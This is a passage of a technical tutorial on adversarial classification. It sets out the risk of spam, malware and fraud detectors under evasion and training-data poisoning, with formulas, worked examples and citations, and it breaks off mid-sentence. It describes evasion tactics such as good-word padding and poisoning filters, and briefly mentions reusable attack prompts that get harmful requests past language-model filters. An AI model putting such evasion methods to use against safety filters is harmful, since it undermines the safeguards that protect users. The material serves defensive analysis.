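# Adversarial classification: how attackers who reshape malicious data separate test risk from training risk

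## What a classifier assumes about its data, and what an attacker changes

Adversarial classification is the study of automatic detectors whose targets try to escape them. Spam filters, malware scanners and card-fraud monitors decide which incoming items to stop, using a rule that a learning algorithm has fitted to past examples. In most uses of machine learning, the data doesn't change in response to the rule, but spammers watch which messages get through, reword the rest and send them again. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early formal treatment of the problem, points out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the process generating the data does not depend on what the data miner does. An adversary makes that assumption false, so a filter that did well on last year's mail can do badly on this year's.

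### Detection as a decision with costs

A spam filter, for example, classifies an email by its features, which are measured properties such as whether a given word occurs. Each past email is labeled either malicious, meaning the filter should flag it, or benign, meaning the filter should let it through. A classifier is a function from features to one of two decisions, flag or pass. It makes a false positive when it flags a benign email and a false negative when it passes a malicious one.

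The two errors rarely do equal harm. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that a missed spam is a slight irritation, whereas a filter that deletes a real message may destroy something important without the user knowing. Moving suspected spam to a separate folder reduces the harm, but if users have to search that folder for lost mail, the filter has saved them little work. Fawcett adds that only the user really knows the ratio of the two harms, which is why researchers have tried values from 1 to over 100.

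Risk puts the errors and their costs into one number, the expected cost per input. Write $\pi$ for the malicious share of all inputs, $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ for the costs of the two errors, and FPR and FNR for the fraction of benign inputs flagged and the fraction of malicious inputs missed. Then

$$R(f) = (1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,\mathrm{FPR}(f) + \pi\,c_{FN}\,\mathrm{FNR}(f).$$

When the inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, this is the classifier's clean risk.

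For example, a hypothetical filter checks whether a message contains suspicious wording and whether the sender's domain is less than a month old. Of 10,000 messages, 8,000 are benign and 2,000 are malicious, so $\pi = 0.2$. The loss is 3 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative.

| Suspicious wording | New domain | Benign messages | Malicious messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
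| yes | yes | 8 | 1,260 | 630 |
| yes | no | 152 | 540 | 14.2 |
| no | yes | 392 | 140 | 1.4 |
| no | no | 7,448 | 60 | 0.03 |

Which rows should the filter flag? For a message with features $x$, flagging costs $c_{FP}\,P(\text{benign}\mid x)$ on average, and passing costs $c_{FN}\,P(\text{malicious}\mid x)$. The best decision is whichever is cheaper, and since nothing ties the decision at one $x$ to the decision at another, making the cheaper choice everywhere minimises the total. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a test on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common $x$ is among malicious inputs than among benign ones:

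$$\text{flag } x \text{ if}\quad \frac{p(x\mid\text{malicious})}{p(x\mid\text{benign})} \;\ge\; \eta = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}}{\pi\,c_{FN}}.$$

This rule is the Bayes classifier, and no other rule that uses the same features has a lower clean risk. Hardt and Recht (2021) derive it this way for general costs in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*.

In the example, $\eta = (0.8 \times 3)/(0.2 \times 1) = 12$, so the filter should flag both rows with suspicious wording and pass the other two. It makes 160 false positives and 200 false negatives, for a total loss of 680, or 0.068 per message. Also requiring a new domain would cut the false positives to 8 but raise the total loss to 764. Flagging on wording alone is therefore the clean-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest clean risk.

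### Where the assumption of one distribution comes in

That calculation assumes a particular joint distribution of features and labels. If future mail follows a different distribution, the ratios in the last column or the threshold will be wrong, and the classifier will no longer be optimal.

In practice nobody knows the distribution and the defender has only a sample. Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way round this: choose, from some family of classifiers, the one with the lowest average cost on the $n$ labelled examples,

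$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{cost}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Hardt and Recht write the true risk as $R = \hat R + (R - \hat R)$. The learning algorithm makes the training risk $\hat R$ small, and generalisation theory bounds the gap $R - \hat R$. For a fixed classifier, the gap shrinks with more data because a sample average approaches its expectation. A classifier chosen by looking at the sample needs a subtler argument, but the usual arguments still assume that the training examples and future inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Theorists in the 1960s already relied on a shared source when they showed that the perceptron, an early linear classifier, would do well on unseen examples if it fitted training data from the same source.

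Cross-validation catches a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, because it tests the classifier on examples that were absent from training. The analyst splits the collected data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, repeats this until each part has served as the test, and averages the results. But Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) stress in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that all ten parts come from the same collected data. That data may include messages that spammers wrote to evade an older filter, but it cannot include messages written to evade this classifier, which did not exist when the analyst collected the mail.

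The shared premise that training data and later data come from the same distribution is called the stationarity assumption. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) explain that this assumption allows the defender to use risk on the training set to estimate risk on data not yet seen. They regard what to do once an attacker breaks the assumption as the central problem of secure learning.

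### What an evading attacker changes

Evasion means changing inputs at test time to escape detection. A spammer might write "che4p" for "cheap", to take an example from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. The attacker's rule for turning an original malicious input $x$ into the one actually sent is the transformation, $A(x)$. What the filter now meets in the malicious class is

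$$p_A(x'\mid\text{malicious}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} p(x\mid\text{malicious}),$$

which says that the new frequency of $x'$ is the combined frequency of all the originals that the attacker turns into it. Dalvi and colleagues note that this is the only probability in the Bayes rule that moves. The features of benign mail keep their distribution, and so do the shares of the two classes.

Suppose the spammers in the example remove all suspicious wording but keep their domains. The malicious column changes from 1,260, 540, 140 and 60 to 0, 0, 1,400 and 600. The benign column stays the same, and $\eta$ is still 12. The attack nevertheless raises the malicious share of messages with a new domain and plain wording from 26% (140 of 532) to 78% (1,400 of 1,792).

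That jump rules out a popular correction, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. The correction is meant for covariate shift, where the frequency of each kind of input changes but the chance that a given input is malicious does not. Here that chance has changed, so reweighting the old examples would apply the old 26% to the new mail. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) calls a change of features within a class, at constant class shares, concept shift if the class determines the features, as seems natural to assume for spam.

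The basic model assumes that the distribution of legitimate mail and the share of mail that is spam both stay fixed. The first assumption is a decent approximation, because ordinary correspondents mostly neither know nor care how the filter works, and a spammer cannot edit their mail. But a spammer can sometimes change what legitimate mail a person receives. Barreno and colleagues describe one who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a spam campaign, which fills the victim's inbox with bounce notices and angry replies that are not spam. The fixed share is less realistic, because a trick that works may tempt spammers to send more. Moreno-Torres and colleagues accordingly allow an adversary to cause any kind of shift. The basic model is narrower, but it isolates the effect of disguise from other changes.

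### Attack volume, poisoning and ordinary drift

A change in the volume of attacks alters $\pi$ but not the distribution of features within each class. In the Bayes rule, this moves the threshold and leaves the likelihood ratios unchanged, the reverse of what evasion does. The change can be large. Fawcett reports that the daily share of spam in one user's mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. In the example, those shares give a threshold $\eta$ of about 6.4 and 0.33, respectively. At the lower threshold, the filter should also flag plainly worded messages from new domains. A defender who can estimate the new share only has to update $\pi$.

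In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the defender learns a bad rule. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who wants a particular sales pitch to get through next month. The spammer mixes the words of the pitch into an innocuous message and sends it now, while the filter is collecting training mail. A filter that only counts words learns that these words are harmless. In evasion, the defender trains on untouched data, as Dalvi and colleagues assume, and the attacker then chooses inputs to get past the finished classifier. The two attacks are fully separate only if the filter is trained once, because a filter that retrains on recent mail also learns from what its attackers sent.

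Ordinary drift is the hardest to tell from evasion because both look like data that change over time, but ordinary drift happens whatever the classifier does. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this intrinsic drift and distinguishes it from performative drift, which the deployed model induces. The paper lists spam, fraud and malware detection among the settings where performative drift is common, and notes that standard drift detectors cannot identify which kind of drift triggered them. The term builds on performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and in which the data distribution is a function $D(\theta)$ of the deployed model's parameters $\theta$. Evasion fits that description, with the attacker's transformation serving as $D$.

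The many methods for learning under drift do not solve the problem of an attacker who adapts to the classifier. According to Dalvi and colleagues, these methods let the data-generating process change, but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". A typical drift method refits the classifier to a window of recent data, assuming that next week will resemble last week. That assumption is reasonable for seasonal changes, because refitting a spam filter does not alter the season. But spammers who adapt to the filter wrote last week's messages to evade last week's rule. Installing a new rule removes their reason for writing spam that way, so the defender has fitted the filter to messages that spammers are about to stop sending.

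Regular retraining may still keep a filter ahead of attackers for long periods if they adapt slowly or find it hard to change their messages. But low risk on recent data no longer guarantees low risk on the data that arrives after deployment.

### Three cases

A counterfactual question helps to sort real examples: had the defender deployed a different detector, would the data have changed in the same way?

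Shopping patterns change with the calendar, which affects the data that fraud detectors receive. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied in-shop transactions on Belgian cards over 92 days in the spring of 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier to tell which day a transaction came from, reasoning that days which are easy to tell apart must differ in their buying patterns. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays. This is ordinary drift, because the calendar does not depend on the choice of fraud detector. Much of the drift is presumably in the benign class, which the basic model of evasion holds fixed, but the study pooled all transactions, so it cannot show whether fraud follows the same pattern. The team addressed the drift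 simply by giving the fraud detector the type of day as an extra feature. This raised its average precision-recall score from 0.199 to 0.204, though the score fell in two of the five test weeks.

Suppose a criminal group writes a new family of ransomware because someone has found a flaw in widely used server software. The files look unlike earlier malware, so the distribution of features within the malicious class shifts, as it does under evasion. But this is also ordinary drift, because the group built its code around the flaw and would have written the same program had the scanner worked differently. Retraining on captured samples should deal with it. Whether a shift counts as drift or evasion therefore depends on its cause, not on which distribution moved. Fawcett recounts a similar case in spam, where advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes in April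 2003 and then died away because of the news, not because of any filter. The ransomware becomes a case of evasion once the group starts running new builds past the scanner and altering whatever it catches.

A simple example of evasion is the spammer who pads messages with words that the filter associates with legitimate mail, which Barreno and colleagues call a good word attack. Biggio, Fumera and Roli work out the best attack on a linear filter, which gives every word a weight and flags a message whose total is too high. A spammer who knows the weights and can change at most $n$ words starts with the largest weight in absolute value and works down, inserting words with negative weights and disguising those with positive ones, until $n$ changes are made. Different weights would lead to different changes, so the spammer would have sent different spam to a different filter. If the filter later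 retrains on the padded messages, correctly labelled as spam, it starts to associate the added words with spam, and legitimate mail that uses them becomes more likely to be blocked. Barreno and colleagues describe attackers who send padded messages for this purpose, which makes the padding a form of poisoning as well.

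## The gap between training risk and risk under attack

In the basic model, an evading attacker raises the fraction of malicious inputs that a filter misses and changes nothing else about the filter's performance. The extra cost is therefore easy to calculate. The clean risk of a classifier $f$ is the sum of a benign term, $(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,\mathrm{FPR}(f)$, and a malicious term, $\pi\,c_{FN}\,\mathrm{FNR}(f)$. When attackers answer $f$ with a transformation $A$, only the malicious term changes:

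$$R_A(f) = (1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,\mathrm{FPR}(f) + \pi\,c_{FN}\,P\big(f(A(x))=\text{pass}\mid\text{malicious}\big).$$

In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) use a training objective of the same form. It adds the losses on unmodified benign examples to the losses on malicious examples as the attacker would rewrite them.

Subtracting the clean risk cancels the benign terms and leaves the attack gap:

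$$R_A(f) - R(f) = \pi\,c_{FN}\,\big[\mathrm{FNR}_A(f) - \mathrm{FNR}(f)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{FNR}_A$ is the miss rate after the attack. The gap is the malicious share, times the cost of a miss, times the rise in the miss rate.

The spam filter that flags suspicious wording missed 200 of 2,000 malicious messages, or 10%. Once spammers remove all such wording, it misses all of them. With $\pi = 0.2$ and a loss of 1 per miss, the gap is $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so the expected loss per message rises from 0.068 to 0.248.

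### When the benign terms cancel

The subtraction works only if benign inputs and the class shares don't change. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that real attacks on detectors are mostly one-sided in this way. They give the example of a spammer, who wants the filter to pass spam and never wants it to block legitimate mail, and extend the point to malware, malicious network traffic, social media bots, insurance claims and financial fraud. Spammers who try to get legitimate mail blocked are an exception, but they do it by poisoning the filter's training data.

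Some attackers may also not adapt. Biggio and colleagues allow for this by treating each class under attack as a mixture of manipulated and untouched inputs. If a random 30% of malicious inputs are manipulated, the miss rate rises 30% as much as it would under a full attack, and the gap shrinks in proportion. Their spam experiment assumes the worst case, in which the attacker rewrites every spam message in the test set.

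### Which inputs the gap counts

The rise in the miss rate has a simpler meaning. Inputs that the filter misses both before and after the attack appear in both rates and cancel, so

$$\mathrm{FNR}_A - \mathrm{FNR} = P(\text{flag before, pass after}\mid\text{malicious}) - P(\text{pass before, flag after}\mid\text{malicious}).$$

An attacker who knows the classifier has no reason to touch a message that already gets through. Li and colleagues build this into their attack model, in which the attacker keeps the original if it already passes, and also if the best rewrite found would still be flagged. The last probability is then zero. Suppose also that attackers find a way through whenever one exists within their budget $B$, and write $c(x,x')$ for the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$. Then

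$$\mathrm{FNR}_A - \mathrm{FNR} = P\big(f(x)=\text{flag, and } f(x')=\text{pass for some } x' \text{ with } c(x,x')\le B \mid \text{malicious}\big).$$

So the gap measures how many malicious inputs the filter catches now but would pass if attackers altered them. A filter can have an excellent detection rate even when attackers could get nearly all the inputs it catches past it this way.

This is a one-sided version of a result from research on image classifiers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an attacker can move inputs of either class by up to $\epsilon$, the error under attack equals the ordinary error plus a "boundary error". The boundary error is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

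They illustrate the gap with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between the two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no errors on clean data. But every input is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe of the other class, so the attacker can cause an error on every input. If the attacker could move inputs from only one class, the error under attack would be 1/2, because the other half of the inputs would stay put. Clean risk is zero in both cases, so the gap can't be detected from it.

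The gap can also be zero if the classes are far enough apart. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that if both classes can move by $\epsilon$, a classifier can avoid all errors only if the classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. If only malicious inputs can move, a little more than $\epsilon$ is enough, because the defender can place the boundary right next to the benign inputs.

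Sometimes a defender can bound the gap without simulating any attack. Pfrommer and colleagues design classifiers that come with a certificate. For each flagged input, the certificate gives a radius within which no change can make the classifier pass it. Let $\Gamma(r)$ be the fraction of malicious inputs that the classifier flags and certifies at radius $r$, so that $\Gamma(0)$ is the ordinary detection rate. If the certificate measures distance in the same way as the attacker's budget, attackers can free at most $\Gamma(0)-\Gamma(B)$ of the class, and

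$$R_A(f) - R(f) \le \pi\,c_{FN}\,\big[\Gamma(0)-\Gamma(B)\big].$$

The true gap may be smaller, since an input without a certificate at radius $B$ may still have no way out.

### A worked example with one score

Suppose a detector gives each input a single suspicion score. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and malicious scores follow $N(4,1)$. Half of all inputs are malicious, and each error has a loss of 1. The two densities are equal at 2, so the clean-optimal classifier, given by the Bayes rule, flags every score above 2.

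Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. The false positive rate is $1-\Phi(2) = 0.0228$, and the miss rate is $\Phi(2-4) = \Phi(-2) = 0.0228$. Therefore

$$R = \tfrac12(0.0228) + \tfrac12(0.0228) = 0.0228.$$

Now let attackers lower a score by up to 2. Any malicious input that started at 4 or below can get down to 2 and pass. Since 4 is the average malicious score, that is half the class, and

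$$R_A = \tfrac12(0.0228) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.2614.$$

The attack gap is $\tfrac12(0.5 - 0.0228) = 0.2386$. The detector's risk under attack is more than eleven times its clean risk, even though the detector and the benign inputs are unchanged.

For a general budget $B$, the miss rate under attack is $\Phi(B-2)$:

| Attack budget | Miss rate | Risk under attack | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0228 | 0.0228 | 0 |
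| 1 | 0.1587 | 0.0907 | 0.0680 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.2614 | 0.2386 |
| 3 | 0.8413 | 0.4320 | 0.4093 |
| 4 | 0.9772 | 0.5000 | 0.4772 |

The second unit of budget does about two and a half times as much harm as the first. Few malicious inputs score near the clean-optimal threshold, so a weak attacker can move only a few across it, while a stronger attacker can also move inputs from the bulk of the class. A defender who tests the detector against a budget of 1 and assumes that harm grows in proportion to budget would expect a gap of about 0.14 at a budget of 2, well below the true gap.

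The two-sided formula would overstate the risk here because it would also let benign scores rise by 2. That would push half of them over the threshold and bring the total risk to 0.5, no better than random guessing. Legitimate senders don't try to look like spammers, so the relevant risk is 0.2614.

The gap also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only 1% of inputs were malicious and the threshold stayed at 2, the gap would be 0.0048, although the miss rate would rise from 2% to 50%. Averaging over all inputs can make a large rise in misses look small unless the loss for a miss is set high enough to reflect the harm. With a loss of 100 per miss, the gap would be 0.477.

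### What more data can fix

What the defender can measure is the training error $\hat R$. Adding and subtracting the clean risk gives

$$R_A(f) - \hat R(f) = \underbrace{\big[R(f) - \hat R(f)\big]}_{\text{generalisation error}} + \underbrace{\big[R_A(f) - R(f)\big]}_{\text{attack gap}}.$$

The first bracket is the usual sampling error. For a threshold fixed at 2 in advance, its typical size is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$, or about 0.0047 with 1,000 examples, 0.0015 with 10,000 and 0.00015 with a million. The second bracket, the attack gap, does not depend on $n$ and stays at 0.2386. With 10,000 examples, it is about 160 times the typical sampling error.

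In practice the learning algorithm sets the threshold from the data, so the attack gap varies a little from one sample to another. With more clean data, a learner that minimises training error gets a threshold closer to 2, and its attack gap approaches 0.2386 rather than zero.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that a better learning method cannot, in general, eliminate the second term. The result covers a broad class of smooth distributions and attackers who can move inputs of either class by up to $r$. In the worst case, the best learning method's risk exceeds the Bayes classifier's clean risk by the sum of two terms, up to constant factors. One falls as the sample grows. The other depends on $r$ but not on the sample size, and it remains even for a defender who knows the distribution exactly.

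The second term shrinks as the attacker gets weaker, at a rate that depends on the distribution. If the probability of each class changes smoothly and few inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class, the term is roughly proportional to $r$. In rougher cases it behaves like a fractional power of $r$, so even a small attack budget can raise the defender's risk substantially. The result concerns the worst distribution among those considered, so a particular detector may do much better. With one-sided attacks and well-separated classes, the loss can be zero.

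More data does help the defender measure the gap. A defender who knows the transformation can estimate $R_A$ by applying it to the malicious examples in the sample and counting the misses again. In the Gaussian example, that means subtracting 2 from each malicious score. The estimate improves as $n$ grows, as sample estimates usually do.

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a defender who knows only a collection $\mathcal T$ of possible transformations. The defender picks the classifier with the lowest training error under the worst transformation in $\mathcal T$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case error with probability at least $1-\delta$, the defender needs a sample of order

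$$\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the family of classifiers, and $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$ contains every rule that first transforms an input and then classifies it. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{vc}$, measures how flexible a family is by the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Allowing for transformations can make learning much harder, because a family with a VC dimension of 1 can have an arbitrarily large VC dimension when combined with $\mathcal T$. But if the transformations are linear and the classifiers begin with a linear step, as ordinary neural networks do, the VC dimension does not increase.

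The guarantee covers only attacks in $\mathcal T$. If the real attacker uses a different attack, the defender will get a precise estimate of the wrong risk, and a larger sample won't reveal the mistake.

### One transformation for the class, or one for each input

So far the attacker has been able to choose a different transformation for each input. Some cruder attackers choose one transformation $T$ from the collection $\mathcal T$ and apply it to everything they send, hoping that it works often enough. Montasser and colleagues give the example of attack prompts for language models, which an attacker can construct before knowing which requests they will accompany.

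The miss rates that the two attackers can achieve satisfy

$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal T} P\big(f(T(x))=\text{pass}\mid\text{malicious}\big) \;\le\; P\big(f(T(x))=\text{pass for some } T\in\mathcal T\mid\text{malicious}\big).$$

The left side describes an attacker who commits to one transformation, and the right side describes an attacker who can choose a different one for each input. The inequality holds because if a fixed $T$ in $\mathcal T$ gets an input past the filter, then some member of $\mathcal T$ does. The event on the left is therefore contained in the event on the right and cannot be more probable. This is true for every $T$, including the attacker's best one.

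The difference can be large. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains a suspicious word or a suspicious link, and that half of all spam has only the word and half has only the link. If the spammer's software must either disguise words in every message or remove links from every message, half the spam gets through. If the spammer can choose the right edit for each message, all of it gets through. When spam and legitimate mail are equally common and each missed spam message counts as a loss of 1, the attack gap is 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

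But "remove whichever suspicious item the message contains" is also a single rule, and a spammer could apply it to the whole class. Pydi and Jog prove more generally that the best single rule does exactly as much harm as attacking each input separately, provided the attacker may use any rule that moves each input no further than the budget allows and meets a technical condition called measurability. The two kinds of attack differ in harm only when something restricts the available rules, such as crude software or a lack of feedback about which messages got through. A defender who assumes such a restriction should have reason to think it will last.

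With a single score and a single threshold, a crude attack can produce the same miss rate as a more selective one. Lowering every malicious score by 2 produces a miss rate of 0.5, and so does lowering only the scores between 2 and 4 to exactly 2. But the two attacks leave the defender with very different data, which matters when the defender retrains. The first leaves malicious scores distributed as $N(2,1)$, while the second leaves a spike at 2 and an untouched tail above 4.

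A crude rule can also backfire. An attack prompt that gets most harmful requests past a filter might look suspicious enough that the filter flags a few requests it would otherwise have passed. The probability of "pass before, flag after" is then above zero, which offsets some of the attacker's gain.

### Contaminated training data

The attack gap assumes that the defender trained on clean data. In *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) deal with the opposite case, where an adversary has contaminated the training data. Their decomposition splits a learned classifier's excess risk into approximation, estimation and robustness terms. Let $f^*$ be the best possible classifier, $f_{\mathcal H}$ the best one in the defender's family, $f_n$ the one that the algorithm would learn from $n$ clean examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the one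 that it learns from contaminated examples. Then

$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal H}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{robustness}}.$$

The approximation term is the extra risk from using a family of classifiers that is too simple, and the estimation term is the extra risk from a limited sample. The robustness term compares two classifiers on the same clean test data, while the attack gap compares one classifier's performance on two sets of test data. A small robustness term therefore does not show that a classifier can resist evasion.

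Suppose the defender in the Gaussian example sets the threshold halfway between the average benign score and the average malicious score. With plenty of clean data, the threshold is 2. An attacker then sends blatant spam with a score of 8 until it makes up a fifth of the malicious training examples. The defender correctly labels this spam as malicious, but it raises the average malicious score to 4.8 and the threshold to 2.4. The risk on clean test data becomes 0.0315, so the robustness term is 0.0087. Collecting more data would dilute a fixed number of planted messages, but would not help if the attacker kept supplying a fifth of the malicious examples.

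The risk of $\tilde f_n$ under evasion is its clean risk plus its own attack gap, so the two kinds of harm add up. If attackers also lower their scores by up to 2, the contaminated detector misses 65.5% of malicious inputs. Its attack gap is 0.3003, and its risk under evasion is 0.3318, compared with 0.2614 for the detector trained on clean data.

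## Why the best classifier under attack is a different one

A defender who expects attackers to adapt can switch to a different classifier, which may remove part of the attack gap but rarely all of it.

Let $f_0$ be the clean-optimal classifier and $f_A$ the attack-optimal classifier, which has the lowest risk under attack when attackers answer each candidate as well as their budget allows. The attack gap of the clean-optimal classifier then splits in two:

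$$R_A(f_0)-R(f_0) = \underbrace{\big[R_A(f_0)-R_A(f_A)\big]}_{\text{avoidable}} + \underbrace{\big[R_A(f_A)-R(f_0)\big]}_{\text{unavoidable}}.$$

The avoidable part is what the defender loses by keeping a classifier built for clean data. It equals the ordinary Bayes classifier's risk under attack minus the lowest achievable risk under attack. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, warns against confusing these two risks. The unavoidable part remains even with the best possible classifier for the given features, costs and attack budget.

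Neither part can be negative. The first is non-negative by definition, and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a two-step argument for the second. Attackers can always leave their inputs unchanged, so $R_A(f_A)\ge R(f_A)$, and no classifier has a lower clean risk than $f_0$, so $R(f_A)\ge R(f_0)$.

The middle quantity in that chain gives $R(f_A)-R(f_0)$, the extra clean risk that the defender accepts by using the attack-optimal classifier and incurs in full if no attack comes. The unavoidable part is this extra risk plus whatever attack gap $f_A$ still has.

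The filter that flags suspicious wording has a risk of 0.068, which rises to 0.248 when spammers clean up their wording. If they can't get older domains, the best filter under attack flags every new domain instead, and its risk is 0.180 per message with or without the attack. The avoidable part of the increase is therefore 0.248 − 0.180 = 0.068, and the unavoidable part is the remaining 0.112. Because the attack doesn't change the new filter's risk, the whole unavoidable part is the extra risk that comes from using this filter when there is no attack.

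### The best threshold in the Gaussian example

In the example with benign scores from $N(0,1)$ and malicious scores from $N(4,1)$, suppose the detector flags scores above $t$ instead of above 2. If attackers can lower a score by up to $B$, then

$$R_A(t) = \tfrac12\big[1-\Phi(t)\big] + \tfrac12\,\Phi(t+B-4).$$

Lowering the threshold slightly flags a few more benign inputs, those with scores just below $t$. It also catches a few more malicious inputs, those that started just below $t+B$ and could barely get under the old threshold. At the best threshold these two effects balance, so $\varphi(t)=\varphi(t+B-4)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For $B<4$, the solution is $t = 2 - B/2$.

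For a budget of 2, the best threshold is 1. The false positive rate rises from 0.0228 to 0.1587, but the miss rate under attack falls from 0.5 to 0.1587. The risk under attack therefore falls from 0.2614 to 0.1587. This removes 0.1027 of the original gap of 0.2386, and the remaining 0.1359 is unavoidable.

If no attack comes, the new threshold has a risk of 0.0800, more than three times the old threshold's 0.0228. This increase in clean risk comes almost entirely from false positives. The table gives the same quantities for other budgets, with differences taken before rounding.

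| Attack budget | Best threshold | Lowest risk under attack | Avoidable part | Unavoidable part | Price of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.0228 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0668 | 0.0239 | 0.0441 | 0.0138 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1587 | 0.1027 | 0.1359 | 0.0573 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3085 | 0.1235 | 0.2858 | 0.1316 |

Switching classifiers does little against very weak attackers. At a budget of 0.2, switching avoids only about 9% of the gap, compared with 43% at a budget of 2. When the budget is small, the old threshold is so close to the best one that moving it hardly changes the risk, because the risk curve is smooth and therefore nearly flat around its minimum.

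For the same reason, protecting against weak attackers sacrifices little accuracy. The loss in this example is roughly $0.0135B^2$, so halving the budget cuts it to about a quarter. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves a similar result for two equally common Gaussian classes with many features. When attackers can move every feature by up to $\epsilon$, the loss is at most of order $\epsilon^2$, and it shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. The paper also notes that practical training methods rarely come this close to the theoretical optimum, so the training method may be responsible for much of the accuracy that robust models lose in practice.

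At a budget of 4, attackers can make the malicious class look exactly like the benign one, so every threshold has a risk of 0.5. Above that budget, the best rule is to pass everything or flag everything. The old threshold of 2 is then slightly worse than having no detector, because it still blocks some benign inputs and catches almost nothing.

### Why no other rule does better

The calculation so far considered only thresholds, but a defender cannot do better by flagging several separate ranges of scores or by flagging some scores at random.

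Take any rule $f$ and suppose attackers lower every malicious score by exactly 2. This is within their budget, so their best answer to $f$ does at least as much harm. The malicious scores now follow $N(2,1)$, and the defender has to tell them apart from benign scores that follow $N(0,1)$. No rule can do that with a risk below the Bayes error for those two distributions, so

$$R_A(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 P_{N(0,1)}(\text{flag}) + \tfrac12 P_{N(2,1)}(\text{pass}) \;\ge\; \Phi(-1) = 0.1587.$$

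A threshold of 1 reaches this bound exactly, so it is optimal among all rules.

More generally, any single attack within the budget gives a lower bound on the risk of every classifier, and a classifier that reaches this bound is optimal. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use this argument to show that linear classifiers are optimal for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, for any number of features.

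Thresholds also suffice in a different model, where an attacker chooses among actions with different rewards and ordinary users behave in a fixed way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) shows that the defender's equilibrium payoff is the same when the defender can use only thresholds, though the defender may have to choose at random among several of them.

### When the optimum does not move

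If the clean-optimal classifier has no attack gap, it is also attack-optimal. For any other classifier $f$,

$$R_A(f)\ge R(f)\ge R(f_0)=R_A(f_0).$$

This covers an attacker with a budget of zero. It also covers a clean-optimal classifier that relies only on features attackers can't change. The existence of such features isn't enough, because the classifier may also use others that attackers can change.

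An attack can also raise the risk without changing the best classifier. Pydi and Jog prove this for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance, when attackers can move inputs of both classes by up to $\epsilon$. The midpoint between the means remains the best threshold until $\epsilon$ reaches half the distance between them.

With several features, the same classifier is unlikely to be best both with and without an attack. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the class means on feature $i$ are $+\mu_i$ and $-\mu_i$. The clean-optimal classifier gives each feature a weight proportional to $\mu_i$. If attackers can move every feature of either class by up to $\epsilon$, the formula that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues use reduces to a weight of size $\max(|\mu_i|-\epsilon,\,0)$. With means of 2 and 0.5 on two features and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the weights go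 from 2 and 0.5 to 1.5 and 0, so the classifier ignores the second feature. The weights keep the same proportions only if every informative feature separates the classes equally well, a condition that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues call "unimaginable to hold in practice".

### The lowest risk as a matching problem

For equally common classes and equal costs, Pydi and Jog give a formula for the lowest risk under attack that doesn't require finding the best classifier first. Attackers can again move inputs of both classes by up to $\epsilon$. Match the benign inputs $x_0$ with the malicious inputs $x_1$ so that as few pairs as possible are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, and let $D_\epsilon$ be the fraction of pairs that are. Then

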